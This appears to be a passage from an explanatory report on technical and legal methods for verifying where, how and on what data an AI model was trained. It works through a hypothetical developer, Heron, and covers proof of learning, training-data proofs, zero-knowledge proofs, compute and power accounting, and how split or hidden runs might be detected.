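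Heron could collect this evidence without the provider's help, and a court's expert could later look up the public measurements. The fingerprint is less well tested because the main comparison was between two different products, which are easier to tell apart than two chips of the same model. The method also shows only the chip's identity and rough location, not what the customer's job computed.

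### From the job to the weights

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they can resume after a crash. Checkpoints can also serve as evidence. In a method called proof of learning, the developer keeps the checkpoints, the order of the training data and the settings of the run. An auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result matches the second.

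*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes strengthening this by having the chips log snapshots of the weights themselves. The developer would then have to supply a training history that accounts for every logged snapshot, so it couldn't leave out a run.

Suppose Heron trains on 10,000 chips for 87 days and saves a checkpoint every two hours. That gives about 1,040 segments. An auditor who re-ran ten of them, chosen at random, would use 200,000 chip-hours, which would cost $500,000 at $2.50 an hour. If Heron had falsified a fifth of the segments, the auditor would have an 89% chance of picking at least one falsified segment. If it had falsified 1%, the chance would be only about 10%.

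Re-running the training also has to give the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and thousands of chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. The auditor can accept small differences, which leaves some room for cheating, or the developer can force a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports tests in which a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown would be much larger for some ways of splitting a model between chips.

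A copyright dispute also depends on which data the model was trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) coined the term "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* for any procedure that convinces an outsider which data produced a set of weights. One of their tests uses the fact that a model briefly performs better on text it has just seen. If Heron says a checkpoint had just processed certain web pages, the checkpoint should predict those pages unusually well. The test is poor at revealing data that Heron added without declaring it, which is what a novelist suing Heron would want to find.

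*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system for detecting undeclared training data. At each training step, the system records hashes of the data and a compact summary of the weights before and after. The summary after one step must match the summary before the next, so nobody can add a step unnoticed. The system also replays a random 1% of steps to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change in the weights. If a developer falsified 500 steps, the chance of the replays missing all of them would be 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%.

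In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system detected nearly every data change large enough to matter. With the work divided between two chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than those tested. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines, which is a weaker guarantee than a secret key inside a chip. The system's records don't include a location, so Heron would still have to tie them to particular chips in B.

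A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Heron could in principle use one to prove that it followed the declared procedure without showing anyone its data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs about a model's output, proofs of each training step, and proofs that the training had some property, such as reaching a claimed level of performance.

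Proving every training step is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. In the paper's own, narrower method, the developer commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the weights predict it. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations the prototype covers. Checking it took under half a second.

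Such a proof does not show where the training happened, but it could help with the problem left by the Munich cases, that an output filter can hide what a model has memorised. If it showed that the model predicted a song lyric far better than similar lyrics published after the training, a court would have evidence of memorisation without anyone seeing the weights.

### Which weights are in use

Anyone can download published weights and compare the file's hash with the one recorded at the end of training. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, also runs a project for signing model files. Comparing hashes and signing files are both inexpensive.

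A hosted model is harder to check, because users see only its answers. Heron could carefully train one model in Singapore to show a court, then sell a different one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights when a protected server starts and refers to that hash in later signed statements, so a user can check which model produced an answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no vendor yet sells certificates that tie each output to the weights that produced it, though researchers have shown how to make them.

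Legitimate changes to a model also alter its hash. For example, companies often round weights to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. Heron would need a signed record of each conversion, or its lawful Singapore model would appear to have no training history.

### Auditing one training run

Suppose Heron tells a regulator that it trained its model in B with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its chips have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, but they averaged 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, because they spent time waiting for data and for each other. The training therefore took 7.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 21 million chip-hours, which is equivalent to running 10,000 chips for about 87 days.

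At $2.50 an hour, the run would have cost about $52 million, so there should be invoices and bank payments for roughly that amount. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers calculate each customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the time, then check the result against billed hours. A provider that can't measure utilisation can assume a standard figure or estimate it from power use.

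Utilisation is the least certain number, but the bill still limits how much compute the run could have used. Even at 100% utilisation, 21 million chip-hours yield only 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold of 10^26. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 at any utilisation above about 13%. These figures assume 16-bit numbers. The same chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations, so the auditor also has to ask which format Heron used.

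A bill can also contradict Heron's account. If the provider in B charged for only 12 million chip-hours, the chips would have needed to run at 69% of their peak to do all the training there, well above what large runs usually achieve. More likely, some of the training happened elsewhere, possibly in Heron's home country.

**Power.** At about 2 kilowatts per chip, as in Abilene, 10,000 chips draw 20 megawatts and use about 42 gigawatt-hours in 87 days. A data centre whose electricity meter never read above 8 megawatts could not have hosted the run as Heron described it. If the meter stayed at 20 megawatts for 120 days, Heron would have to account for another 33 days, enough for about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put a second model above the EU threshold. The extra power might only have been used to serve customers, though. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International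 Agreements About AI Development*, expect it to be difficult to identify the type of work from power readings when a well-resourced operator wants to disguise it.

**Training logs.** Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 3 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 12.5 trillion tokens. If Heron's logs listed only 2 trillion tokens, Heron would have to explain whether it had used each text about six times or left some data out. The regulator could also compare the logs with the training summary that Heron publishes for the EU.

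Although any of these records could be false, Heron would need help from several other companies to falsify them all consistently. It could edit its own logs in an afternoon, but the invoices come from the cloud provider, the meter readings from the electricity company, and the payment records from a bank.

### Split runs, hidden runs and trade secrets

Heron could divide the run between data centres in four countries. Each site would process its own share of the data and regularly exchange updates with the others, so that all four held the same weights. Each provider would bill for about 5.2 million chip-hours, or 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so no provider's records would show a run above 10^25 FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

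For copyright, what each site copied matters more than how much compute it used. If Heron loaded a novelist's books only at the site in France, French law would govern that copying, however small the site's share of the compute. The logs would have to record which data went to which site. Many of the research methods don't establish this, and the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover training across several data centres.

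**Later training elsewhere.** Heron might pretrain a model in B and then fine-tune it at home in A. Each stage needs its own evidence, and the hash of the weights that leave B must match the hash of the weights that the job in A starts from. Otherwise, Heron could have trained the model further in between.

The later stage is easier to overlook because fine-tuning with 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 29 days, which could go unnoticed among a large data centre's ordinary work. But fine-tuning may use the most sensitive material, such as customers' conversations or a licensed archive, and A's law would apply to this stage.

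An auditor who re-runs Heron's declared training steps learns little if Heron started from weights it had already trained in A without declaring it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer that first trains on its own scraped data and then continues on data it is willing to declare. The auditor therefore has to examine the starting weights. Choi and colleagues have the developer commit in advance to the random number that generates the initial weights, so it can't choose convenient ones later.

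Another simple test is to check the model's error at the start of training. A new model with random weights guesses almost evenly among all possible tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token, should be about ln(100,000), or 11.5. A much lower error would mean that the model had already learned something.

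None of this exposes a hidden model that only wrote training data for the declared one. The declared run would be genuine, so the auditor would have to ask where its synthetic text came from. Baker and colleagues also propose looking for unreported computing at known sites. If the declared jobs ran unexpectedly slowly, or the chips used more power than those jobs needed, something else was probably running too.

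Heron might also want to prove that its data centre in A did no training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols that check whether a data centre's work is split into separate compartments, which is possible when answering users but not in frontier training. The protocols do this without revealing confidential information. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical version, with fast links inside groups of, for example, 128 chips and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to users but would be too slow for a group to take part efficiently in a large training run.

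**Trade secrets.** Most of these checks need the weights, the data or the code, which are a developer's most valuable assets. Confidential computing can let an auditor run an agreed test without seeing this material. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues also describe a shared cluster in which the auditor supplies and guards the computers while the developer controls everything that leaves the room.

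In a lawsuit, a judge can often use older methods, such as letting only lawyers and experts bound to secrecy see the material. This works only if the court has power over the developer, and a German court may not have it if Heron keeps its records in B.

### How soon this could work

Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether rival governments could check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for months. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

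1. security features in the chips;
2. taps on the network between chips;
3. sensors that measure things like power use, backed by re-running some of the work;
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

They conclude that states could eventually become confident in such a system. But until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the first three layers. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

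Scher and Thiergart similarly think governments with the political will could probably verify many agreements, even if the need arose very soon. Most of the technical methods need years of research, but inspectors with physical access to data centres could often take their place. They estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor for existing chips in under two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a somewhat more optimistic assessment, finding that some agreements are verifiable with existing hardware.

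Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype of their zero-knowledge system in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new chips built for verification. They estimate that it would cost the developer 2% to 10% of the price of a $100 million training run. Nobody has measured this cost on a frontier run, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems, so 36 months looks optimistic.

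All of these forecasts concern governments that may use their intelligence services to cheat. A civil court usually deals with a company that has invoices, emails and former employees, and in many countries it only has to decide what is more likely than not. In the Getty case, an internal chat helped the judge decide what Stability knew about its training data. A legislature could already require developers and cloud providers to keep allocation logs, bills and checkpoint hashes for several years. Under such a rule, a government could still hide a training run, but Getty would have been able to request these records.
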